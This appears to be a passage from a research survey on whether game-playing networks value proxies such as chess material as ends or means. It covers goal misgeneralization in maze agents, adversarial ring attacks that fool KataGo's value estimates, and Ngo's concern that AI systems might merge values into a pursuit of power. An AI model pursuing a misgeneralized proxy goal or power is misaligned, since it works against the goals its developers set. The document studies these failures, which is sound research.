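Training on these positions would discourage the network's caution. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, the resulting training target gave the winning move an average weight of 93%. But such positions are rare, and in ordinary games a player who leaves a piece to be taken usually loses it. The network seems to have learned a rule that works on average and applied it where it fails. In these puzzles, the safety of its pieces has too much influence on its choice of move,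 even though it was never rewarded for keeping them. With enough search, Leela still finds most of the sacrifices.

### Tracing a missed checkmate

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed a single decision through a larger Leela network. They trained simplified stand-ins for each layer that describe its computation using a few active features at a time. Many features have a plain meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here", and they checked some of these features against rules. They could then strengthen, remove or copy a feature and see how the move probabilities changed.

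In their main example, White can give mate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, slightly less than the 35.8% it gave to taking a knight with a pawn. The researchers traced this preference to a feature that marked White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. When they removed that feature, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. They conclude that the network was overestimating its need to defend. From the move probabilities alone, someone could easily have concluded that it was overvaluing material.

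A different intervention showed that the network uses information about which squares are defended. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends, and it was inactive on h7. Copying the feature to h7, as though the rook guarded the pawn there, cut the probability of the mating move to 9.3%.

The example also shows how a network can use information even when an intervention on it has little effect. Three features in different layers represent the fact that White's bishop supports the queen on h7. The mate depends on the bishop, but removing the bishop's contribution to all three features lowered the mating move's probability only from 28.8% to 23.4%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the network spreading such information over many similar features. Subtracting twice each feature's normal strength reduced the probability to 0.7%, but this pushes the activations past zero, perhaps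 to values that never occur in play, so it may damage other computations too.

Material would be at least as hard to remove, because every occupied square contributes to it. Lin and colleagues list features that include individual pieces, captures and the predicted result, but not the material balance. Their list is not exhaustive, and they traced the choice of move, not the value output.

The layer where a network uses a concept can also change with the network's settings. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players of any chosen rating. Litman removed one attention head at a time and measured the effect on forks. When the rating setting rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of these effects increased by half a layer to nearly a whole layer, although the network's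 weights stayed the same. Removing a concept from one layer could therefore work under one setting but miss the layer where the network uses the concept under another.

### What would show that a network has stopped using material

Suppose White is a knight ahead and an early checkpoint gives the position a value of +0.6. Researchers replace the signal for material balance with the signal from a similar position with equal material, and the value falls to +0.2. They do the same at a late checkpoint, and the value stays at +0.6. Without the early result, they couldn't tell whether the network had stopped using material or the intervention had failed.

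The late result would still need several checks. The network might recompute the piece count from the pieces' locations, so the researchers would have to replace the signal in every layer where it could reappear, then use both linear and flexible probes to confirm that it was gone. They would have to leave king safety and piece activity intact, because changes there could cancel the effect of the missing material. Random interventions of the same size would show how much the value moves under any disturbance that large. The test should also cover quiet positions and endgames, since a knight that has no effect on the value during a mating attack may affect it everywhere else. The researchers should decide beforehand how small an effect counts as none, for example a change in value of less than 0.01 for a knight.

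None of the studies of chess networks described so far has done this. The interventions on Leela changed its choice of move but did not test the role of material in its value output. Pálsson and Björnsson retrained Stockfish's network instead of altering the signals inside it, and McGrath and colleagues' value regressions involved no intervention. Still, the existing results give little reason to expect that material is unused. Queen advantage was the most important of the six concepts in Stockfish, and material kept a substantial weight in AlphaZero's value output. Sandmann and colleagues' value readings support the narrower claim that a network can rate a position highly when it is about to lose a piece.

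## Tests in which the proxy and the goal come apart

Researchers can also test what an agent has learned without looking inside its network. They train it in situations where a proxy always coincides with the real goal, then put it in situations where the two differ and watch which one it follows. During training, an agent that follows the proxy can earn as much reward as one that follows the goal, so researchers can't tell them apart by reward alone.

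A low score in a new situation doesn't show that an agent is pursuing a different goal, because the agent may simply be acting incompetently. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the first systematic experiments of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They use the term goal misgeneralization only when an agent scores badly but still acts competently towards some other goal. Their formal definition compares two probabilities of the path τ that the agent follows. p_agt(τ) is the average probability over agents that each pursue some goal, and p_dev(τ) is the average over simple devices that only react to what is in front of them. Goal misgeneralization requires a low reward and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

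They tried this definition on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability above 99.9% that a goal-seeker had produced a path leading efficiently to the goal's old location, and 7% for a path that wandered at random. The calculation is impractical for anything as large as a video game, so in the main experiments the researchers judged the behaviour by watching it.

### Coins, cheese and keys

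Langosco and colleagues trained agents on simple video games with up to 100,000 levels. Each agent had a policy and a value function but no search.

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to a random place, the agent generally ran past it to the end. The agent still missed the coin less often than one that couldn't see it would have, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour.

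The researchers also measured the value function's output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference, even though it was the only source of reward. In every training level the wall predicted the reward as well as the coin did, so a network that had learned about the wall first could ignore the coin, much as Kamin's rats ignored the light.

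The policy had learned something different from the value function. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The value function gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so a policy that followed those estimates would have stopped there or turned back. Inferring the value function from the agent's behaviour would therefore have given the wrong result.

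Two maze experiments varied the proxy:

- A mouse learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In further runs, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.
- An agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape.

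Keys in the keys-and-chests maze are the closest parallel to material in chess, because they are useful only as a means to the goal. Each key opens one chest, and the agent earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although this delayed its reward. Sometimes it even tried to reach the on-screen pictures of keys it had already collected.

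Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because it came across them more often than it opened chests. But they examined the value function only in CoinRun, so the extra keys show how the policy behaved, not how much value the agent's value function assigned to a spare key.

### How often the proxy has to fail in training

A few exceptions during training can be enough to teach the difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more reliably. But this figure does not carry over to other tasks, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found when they built three similar mazes and varied the share of levels that separated the proxy from the goal:

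| Maze | Proxy | Share of separating levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | The corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | Collecting keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | The dish | About 1% |

They also proved that an agent can keep following the proxy if the proxy fails in only a small share of training levels. Suppose the best possible return in every level is 1, and the proxy fails in 1% of training levels. An agent that always follows the proxy, and earns nothing in those levels, averages 0.99. If training stops within 0.02 of the best average, it may produce this agent. In a new setting where the proxy fails 95% of the time, the same agent averages 0.05. The theorem shows only that such an agent can be nearly optimal in training. Whether training produces it depends on which feature is easier to learn.

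Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy that chooses training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best return possible in that level. An agent that follows the proxy has high regret only in levels where the proxy fails, so those levels come up more often. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of the underlying levels. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible return exactly, worked in all three mazes even when the proxy and the goal differed in only 0.001% of the underlying levels.

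In practice, the best possible return is usually unknown. When the program estimated it from the agent's own best attempts, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task. In levels with few chests, the agent seldom opened them all by chance, so the program's estimate was too low and it missed the levels that mattered.

### Preferences that outlast their reward

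If training has already attached value to a proxy, later training on a different goal may not remove that value. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of different shapes and colours in mazes. Twelve were trained on one object, and 96 on one object and then another. Each agent was then tested on 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never had to choose between.

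The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, used the scores to predict held-out choices, and correctly predicted the more popular object in 90% of the pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem, so neither feature is always easier to learn.

After the second stage, agents still placed some value on features of the first goal, even when the second goal lacked them. These earlier features also reduced how much the agents learned to value new ones. An agent that learned to reach a black cross and then a red cross came to value crosses more strongly, but it valued red much less than it would have if the first object had not been a cross.

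### KataGo's confidence in doomed groups

Unlike the small agents in these mazes, which had no search, KataGo combines a strong network with search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) still found positions where its value estimates fail badly. They trained an opponent only to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it won 97% of its games when KataGo ran about 4,000 simulations per move, more than enough to outplay any human.

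The opponent let KataGo build a large group of stones that formed a ring, then surrounded and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo's value network typically gave KataGo more than a 99% chance of winning. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker's value network gave less confident estimates, which changed much more gradually.

KataGo's author, David Wu (lightvector on a Go forum), thinks the network learned a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe. Roughly, it starts somewhere on the group and follows the stones in every direction, adding up liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the count goes round again and includes the same liberties several times. For example, a ring with 6 liberties should lose a capturing race against a neighbouring group with 9, but if the network counts each of the ring's liberties twice, it gets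 12 and predicts that the ring will win.

Wu estimates that the shortcut gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of ordinary games, so training puts little pressure on the network to replace it with something harder to compute. Wu found similar problems with rings in two other Go networks that different teams had trained. The network's activations also fit the idea that the ring itself matters. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, with the ring intact in one and broken in the other. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few places in layer 26.

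More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. The search scores unfinished lines with the same network, so it makes the same mistake on most lines that stop before the capture.

In an earlier attack, KataGo, playing without search, passed while a few enemy stones remained inside its large territory. The attacker passed too, which ended the game. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win. Under the computer rules, the stones stayed on the board and spoiled the territory, so KataGo lost. At the time, some observers suggested that KataGo was just following human scoring habits.

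Wang and colleagues reject this. They had switched off KataGo's optional settings for playing under human conventions. All the rules KataGo supports score the board automatically, and the match used rules that were common in its training. KataGo therefore lost by the standard that had determined its reward. This argument concerns only the passing trick. In the ring attack, the attacker actually captures the stones, so scoring conventions make no difference.

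### How well the defences have held

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with dangerous rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They also tried two defences of their own. The first trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly.

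| Defended network | KataGo-style simulations per move | Wins for a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used rings, but the rings differed in size and in the stones inside them. A human player handles these variations with about equal ease, but networks that had learned to resist one often could not resist another. The extra training seems to have taught them to handle particular kinds of ring, but not to judge in general whether a ring is safe.

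The defences did make attacks harder. Against the network from the nine-round defence, another new attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. The transformer's failure suggests that convolution is not the main cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which the program plays only opponents with the same strengths and weaknesses.

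These attacks show that KataGo can misjudge who is winning. Its value function relied on a feature that usually predicts a group's survival, even in positions where that feature was misleading. The attacks are not evidence that KataGo prefers large groups or liberties to victory.

### When AlphaZero's two outputs disagree

Smaller games allow a more complete check, because a computer can work out the correct result of every position. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe and compared its value output with the correct result in every legal position.

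With search, the program soon played perfectly, but its value output still made large mistakes. It predicted a loss with great confidence in some winning positions. On AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1, the largest possible squared error is 4, and a noticeable number of errors exceeded 3.5. The errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never reached. In some of these, the policy output chose the winning move while the value output predicted a loss.

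AlphaZero's loss allows this because it trains the two outputs on separate targets and contains no term that makes them agree. To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues worked out what the program would play if it relied on its value output alone:

π_v(a | s) = exp(v(s_a)) / Σ_b exp(v(s_b)),

where s_a is the position after move a, and v is its value for the player who made the move. They then calculated how far this differs from the program's usual move probabilities π_p, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π_p log(π_p / π_v).

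Suppose there are two legal moves, one that wins and one that loses, and π_p gives the winning move a probability of 100%. If the value output correctly rates the winning move +1 and the losing move −1, π_v gives the winning move a probability of 88%, and the divergence is 0.13. If the value output reverses these ratings, π_v gives the winning move 12%, and the divergence is 2.13. The divergence isn't zero even when π_p and π_v rank the moves the same way, so it is more useful for comparing networks than for judging one alone.

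Grupen and colleagues reduced the divergence by up to 76% with a modified version of AlphaZero. During training, it sometimes chose moves by its value output, and it also learned from the rotated or mirrored positions whose values differed most from those of the originals.

Visiting more positions does not by itself remove the contradiction. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a 2023 thesis that continues this work, a version of AlphaZero that started its training games from random positions visited every position directly, yet its policy and value outputs still disagreed strongly. The value output can therefore disagree with the policy output even about familiar positions, which is a separate problem from being wrong about unfamiliar ones.

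Leela's "forgotten" chess puzzles showed the reverse pattern, with the value output usually right and the policy output too cautious. A program's moves, whether good or bad, are therefore unreliable evidence about its value function.

A program can play ordinary games perfectly and still have weaknesses in other positions, and larger games reveal more of them. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports that plain AlphaZero played Connect Four strongly but matched perfect play in only 33 of 56 randomly sampled positions. Search does not always find what the network misses. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes a five-heap position in Nim, a matchstick game with a known winning rule, where an AlphaZero-style program failed to find the winning move after four million simulations.

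### Why material in chess is different

The failures have several things in common, though tic-tac-toe fits only in part:

| Case | Training situations that could correct the error | What the network relied on | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | None | The end wall for value, moving right for policy | None |
| Keys and chests | None | Keys | None |
| Rings in Go | Fewer than about 1 in 1,000 ordinary games | Probably a count that repeats liberties | Too little, even at ten million simulations |
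| Tic-tac-toe | Few or none for the worst errors | Unknown | Enough to hide the errors in play |

In the first three cases, the feature the network used was also easier to learn than the one it needed. Material is easy to learn too, but chess games contain many positions where it is a poor guide to the result. The material count is misleading during almost every exchange, and many endings are drawn even though one side has an extra piece. If only one in a hundred of AlphaZero's 44 million training games had contained a sound sacrifice, it would still have had 440,000 examples.

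Self-play also makes such examples more common, because search often finds winning attacks against a side that overrates its extra material. The program has much less chance to learn about doomed rings in Go, because the attack takes many moves and both sides evaluate the ring as safe, so neither is likely to start it.

This protection is weaker for unusual sacrifices whose benefits take many moves to appear. AlphaZero learned these sacrifices late, and Leela's policy output still sometimes assigns a low probability to them. Chess networks may therefore value material incorrectly in rare kinds of position even if they value it well in most games.

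### Changing the rules of chess

A more decisive test would be to take a network that has learned standard chess and continue training it through self-play under rules where material no longer helps. One candidate is losing chess, in which players must capture whenever they can and a player who runs out of pieces wins.

At each checkpoint, the researchers would fit two regressions to the same positions. One would predict the results of games played from those positions, to measure what an extra knight is now worth. The other would predict the network's value output without search, to measure how much an extra knight adds to it. Suppose a knight used to add 0.40 to the value output and now makes no difference to the results. If each round of training removes a tenth of the remaining error, the knight's weight in the second regression falls to 0.14 after 10 rounds and below 0.04 after 22. If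 the weight levels off at 0.10 while the knight still doesn't improve results, the network has kept part of its old valuation.

The test would need some precautions:

- Some training games should start with unequal material. Otherwise the program might avoid the very positions that would correct it.
- A second network should learn the new rules from scratch. An extra knight may still go along with other advantages, and this network would show how much weight is normal.
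- The researchers should track the policy output separately, since it may change faster or slower than the value output.
- The network should receive no input that identifies the rules. With such an input, a network trained on both games could learn a separate valuation for each and switch between them at once.

None of the studies described here included this test. Tomašev and colleagues changed the rules of chess, but they trained a new network for each variant, so no network had to unlearn an old valuation. Lomasov and colleagues used Chess960 positions, which change the starting arrangement but not the goal.

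The closest evidence comes from Brown and Young's two-stage mazes, which suggest that a network could keep some of its old valuation after the rules change. But the second stage of those mazes usually contained only the new goal, so an agent lost nothing by still valuing the old one. Every chess position contains pieces, so a network that still overrated them would make wrong predictions from the first game under the new rules. Its weight on material should therefore fall faster than the old preferences did in the mazes.

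## What internal evidence can say about means and ends

If a network put less weight on a knight after a change of rules, it would have revised its estimate of what a knight leads to, but its goal could have stayed the same. The same is true of every rise and fall in AlphaZero's weight on material during training, because its only reward is the result of the game. Similarly, someone who wants money only for what it buys will care less about a pay rise once prices have gone up, but will still want the same things.

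An imperfect network could still rate a position higher for having a rook, whether or not the rook affects the result. Looking for this effect first requires defining what it would mean for a network to treat material as an end.

### A test for an internal reward

One workable definition of a network's ends is the reward that would make its value estimates correct. Suppose the value output behaves as though White received a small extra reward for each move spent a knight ahead. In any position, the output would then include the extra rewards still to come, so it would drop slightly with each move as one fewer remained.

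An exact value function shows no such drift. AlphaZero earns nothing before the end of the game and does not discount, so the average result from a position s equals the average result from the positions that follow it:

V(s) = E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the position after the move actually played, and all values are from White's side. When the game ends, the result z takes the place of V(s′). For the network's own output v, define the surplus as

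d(s) = v(s) − E[v(s′)].

If the output contains an internal reward m(s) for being in position s, then v(s) = m(s) + E[v(s′)], and the surplus, v(s) − E[v(s′)], equals m(s). For example, if a network's output falls by an average of 0.01 per move for as long as White stays a knight ahead, the network is valuing the position as though White received a reward of 0.01 for each move spent a knight ahead.

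Only the average change in value matters here. If the value is 0.2 and Black is equally likely to find or miss a defence, the next value might be 0 or 0.4, but the surplus is still zero because those two values average 0.2. If the value typically changes by about 0.1 from move to move, researchers would need about 400 positions for a surplus of 0.01 to reach twice its standard error, and about 40,000 for a surplus of 0.001.

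The way AlphaZero plays can also distort the test. Search picks the move with the highest estimated value, which is often an overestimate. Suppose two moves are equally good and the network rates each 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, at random. At least one rating is too high three times in four, so the value after White's chosen move is on average 0.05 too high. Black's choices bias it by the same amount in the other direction, so the test should span a move by each side. Researchers would also have to play the test games to the end, because if a player resigns over a mistaken evaluation, the recorded loss can make that evaluation look correct.

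Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) provide the closest published data in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They took 400,000 positions from human games, recorded Leela's evaluation of each on the scale from −1 to +1, played Leela's recommended move, and recorded the evaluation again.

| Search nodes per evaluation | Changed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
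|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

In one position the recommended move was a blunder that allowed White to mate, and Black's estimated chance of winning dropped from 68% to zero. Fluri and colleagues also tested positions with only one legal move, which removes any bias from choosing among moves. At 400 nodes, the evaluation still changed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of them. They measured the size of each change but not its direction, and they did not sort positions by material. Their figures therefore indicate how much noise could hide an internal reward, but not whether Leela has one.

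The same study gives a reason to be cautious about a network that passes this test. Stockfish's hand-tuned formula adds points for material by design. When Fluri and colleagues gave it as much search as NNUE, its evaluation changed by more than 0.05 after 23.2% of recommended moves, compared with 25.6% for NNUE. If a piece is on the board both before and after a move, its points cancel when one evaluation is subtracted from the other, even if they are far too high.

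### Why estimation error looks the same

Suppose White is a knight ahead and the true average result is +0.50 throughout. The network outputs 0.70 with twenty moves left, 0.60 with ten and 0.51 with one, because its error shrinks as the result becomes easier to predict. Its output falls by 0.01 a move, exactly as it would if the network had an internal reward of 0.01 for each move with the extra knight.

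The problem is general. Add up the surpluses over a whole game and every value in between cancels, which leaves v(s₀) − z. On average, then,

v(s₀) = E[z + Σ d(sₜ)].

The numbers the network returns are always the exact values for some reward, namely the game result plus the surpluses. Anyone can therefore describe a mistaken estimate of the game result as a correct estimate of this other reward.

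Some of these descriptions are absurd. If a network always rates White's queen 0.10 too high, the surplus is zero while the queen stays on the board and 0.10 when White loses it. Taken literally, this means the network has an internal reward for losing queens. It is mathematically the same as potential-based shaping with a potential of −0.10 for the queen.

Watching the program play would not show whether the extra 0.20 is an error or a reward, because search uses only the network's outputs, and two networks with identical outputs lead to identical moves. The training loss is also the same in both cases, (0.70 − 0.50)² = 0.04. Valuing material for its own sake would be just another prediction error in AlphaZero's value output, and training would tend to remove it.

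Where the surplus occurs is more informative. If the network misjudges knight endings, the surplus should be largest there and vanish in positions that the network judges well. A surplus of similar size for every knight, even in games that White is certain to win, would be harder to explain as misjudgement. AlphaZero's needless captures of its own queens in won positions are weak evidence against any large, uniform surplus of this kind.

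### Working back from behaviour to reward

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and found that there are many. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

A chess program's choices can narrow the range of rewards it might be maximising. If a win is worth 1 and a draw 0, and the program chooses a certain win over a draw with an extra queen, its bonus for the queen could still be anything below 1. If it also prefers a certain win to a line that keeps the queen, wins 99% of the time and otherwise draws, the bonus must be below 0.01. More choices of this kind can push the limit towards zero, provided that the program always picks the best move by its own reward.

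Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that proviso. They describe an agent as a reward R plus a planner p, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, and they ask which pairs produce the observed policy π. For any reward at all, some planner does. Applied to a program that plays winning chess, their degenerate pairs would include these:

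- a reward of zero and a planner that plays these moves regardless of the reward
- a reward of 1 for each move the program in fact plays, and a planner that looks only at the next reward
- a reward for losing, and a planner that picks the worst available move

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not exclude such pairs. The first two pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be, because they need little more description than the policy itself. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a program. A sensible account of human biases is longer. The argument depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely. They propose adding assumptions about the person's reasoning that observation alone cannot supply.

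AlphaZero is an easier case than a person because part of its planner is public. In the code, search favours moves with high average values, so AlphaZero can't be a system that is rewarded for losing and searches for the worst move. The code does not show how the network arrives at those values.

Knowing the values themselves helps a great deal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* ranks different kinds of data by how much of the reward they reveal. An optimal policy leaves the most freedom, because almost any function can serve as the value function as long as the same actions come out best. More is gained from an agent that makes mistakes, if their probability falls in a known way as they become more costly. The frequencies then show how much better one action is than another, and the main remaining freedom is potential-based shaping. With the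 exact action values Q and the rules, one can simply subtract:

E[R(s, a, s′)] = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)].

With γ = 1 and an average over moves, this is the surplus from the consistency test. The only thing left undetermined is how the reward for an action divides among its possible outcomes. Suppose the reward is 0.1 when Black takes an offered knight and −0.1 when Black declines, with both replies equally likely. The reward averages zero and does not affect the values, but against a new opponent who always takes the knight, it is 0.1 every time. The same paper proves that, because of this ambiguity, the old data put no limit on the expected reward wherever a change of environment gives actions different consequences.

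The subtraction recovers the reward only if the values are exact for that reward. A trained network's values are approximate, so the result is the reward plus the network's errors, and the numbers alone are not enough to separate the two.

### When people choose between means

Data from people also mix means and ends. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. To help her, an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

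Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed a model of choice that keeps the two apart. It scores a short stretch of behaviour by its bootstrapped return,

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T),

which is the reward collected along the way plus the person's own estimate of what will follow. In their chess example, a person often prefers stretches in which the opponent loses the queen, though the person's only goal is to win. The bootstrapped model can attribute those choices to V instead of to a reward for the queen.

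Both r and V are unknown, but the data can separate them because r counts at every step and V counts only once. Suppose two stretches of play end in the same position with White a queen ahead, but White has had the extra queen for ten moves in the first and one move in the second. A person who wants the queen only as a means should be indifferent between them, while a person who values having it should prefer the first. AlphaZero's value output can't be used for this comparison because it rates the position reached and is nearly the same however long White has had the queen.

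The model also works when the person has false beliefs. Suppose someone wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly thinks that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure. They will prefer stretches in which the robot moves left. A method that assumes the person understands the grid would assign reward to the left edge itself. The bootstrapped model represents the mistake in V and leaves r unchanged.

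Marklund and Van Roy prove that if r and V together reproduce all of a person's choices, then r must rank whole futures as the person does. The proof assumes that the person judges each stretch by the future they imagine after it, and that the imagined future eventually forgets how it began. A long series of chess games fits the second assumption better than a single game, whose result is permanent.

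### Does AlphaZero pursue its reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, and Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, have argued about this online. Turner holds that a system built by training a network on a signal and then improving it with search does not necessarily care about that signal. It might care about something that accompanied reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. Branwen replies that search corrects such substitutes. As the search tree grows, more lines reach final positions, where the rules determine the true result, and in the limit only those results matter. On this view, the network is a cache of approximate answers that reduces the amount of search needed.

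Branwen's claim about the limit of unlimited search is right, since chess is a finite game. Real programs stay very far from that limit, and the search they can run corrects only some of the network's errors. In Fluri and colleagues' data, large changes in the evaluation became much rarer with more search, and Leela's search finds most of the sacrifices that its network rejects. But even ten million simulations per move did not protect KataGo from the ring attack.

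Networks running without search give Turner's claim more support. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's policy output favoured keeping its pieces safe over winning, which is the type of correlate he has in mind. This shows that the network relies on piece safety, but whether that amounts to caring about it is partly a question of definition, and Turner allows that he and Branwen may use "optimisation target" differently. He also says he would agree with Branwen if most of the system's strength came from searching on the reward itself, which he thinks is not true of AlphaZero. Winning is another of his examples, but in chess it always coincides with reward, so no ordinary game can show which of the two AlphaZero pursues.

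Unlike the maze and CoinRun agents, AlphaZero has its reward function in the running program, because its search scores every final position it reaches by the rules. This difference favours Branwen. Researchers could measure how much it matters by reversing the scoring inside the search, so that being mated counts as a win, without retraining the network. Suppose one move allows mate, and half of the program's 800 simulations of that move reach the mate and score +1. The other half stop earlier, at positions the network still rates −0.9. The average is +0.05, so the program chooses this move over a quiet one rated 0 and allows the mate. If only 300 simulations reach the mate, the average is −0.19 and the program plays the quiet move. The point at which the choice changes would show how the aim of the whole system divides between the search and the network.

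### Value systematization

Ends themselves might also change. In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo uses the title term for a process in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He describes it as a compromise between simplifying values and preserving existing ones. For example, someone who values honesty as an end may become a utilitarian, come to see honesty only as a means to good outcomes, and start lying whenever that is useful. Ngo worries that advanced AI systems might merge values such as curiosity and gaining access to more tools into a general pursuit of power.

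He also describes the opposite process, value concretization. An AI that values acquiring resources, and then trains only where money is the sole resource, may end up valuing only money. The agent in the keys-and-chests maze may have come to value keys in a similarly narrow way.

AlphaZero's history fits Ngo's notion of belief systematization better than his notion of value systematization. He defines values as things the agent finds desirable in themselves, and nothing in AlphaZero's training made material one of those. In belief systematization, an older belief becomes a special case of a wider one, as Newton's mechanics did within general relativity. Similarly, the trained network combines material with later concepts in a single estimate of the result, and "a knight is worth three pawns" holds as the average of estimates that vary with the position.

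One commenter on Ngo's essay asked why an agent would ever replace its original values with a simpler rule. If it values X, Y and Z, and a simpler rule W generates all three, the agent can use W as a shortcut for planning and still care about X, Y and Z. On this view, people who lose sight of their original values are drifting, which an ideal agent would not do. Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to settle conflicts, or even to determine what counts as a lie, so an agent that corrects confused thinking has a reason to replace them. The commenter replied that an agent can act on conflicting values by weighing them against each other, without replacing either.

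Another commenter pointed out that chess has an objectively correct systematization, winning the game. This limits what chess can show about Ngo's idea. In AlphaZero the loss function determines the broader quantity, whereas in his cases the agent or its training has to arrive at a new end without such a standard. A relevant experiment would have to instil an end, then test whether later training absorbs it. Brown and Young's two-stage mazes come close to this, and the old preferences that persisted there look more like conservatism. Ngo calls the idea very speculative.

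### Asking language models what they value

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, have no output trained to estimate the result of a game. They learn first by predicting text and later from various rewards. Researchers have mostly studied these models' values by offering them choices.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked 23 models which of two described states of the world they preferred. They fitted a utility to each state so that a larger gap between two utilities meant a more reliable choice, and the fit was better for larger models. They then tested for instrumental value in 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two final ones. If the first start leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the second 20%, and the endings have utilities of 1 and 0, then starts that matter only as means should have utilities of 0.7 and 0.2.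 This is the same condition as before, V(s) = E[V(s′)]. The mismatch between the fitted utilities and the values expected under this condition was smaller in larger models. It stayed large when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the method does not detect instrumental structure everywhere.

The result shows that the models' stated preferences fit together as means and ends would, but it doesn't show that the models work out consequences. People already prefer situations that usually turn out well, so a model that absorbed those preferences from text would give much the same answers.

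Such utilities may not motivate a model's behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who did not know the outcome compared entries written for outcomes the model ranked high with entries written for outcomes it ranked low. Entries for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain. The models could write better, since entries written after a plain appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, and the appeal helped in 25 of the 28 combinations. In these tasks, a high-ranked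 outcome gave the models no detectable incentive to write well, so the utilities are poor evidence of ends that guide behaviour.

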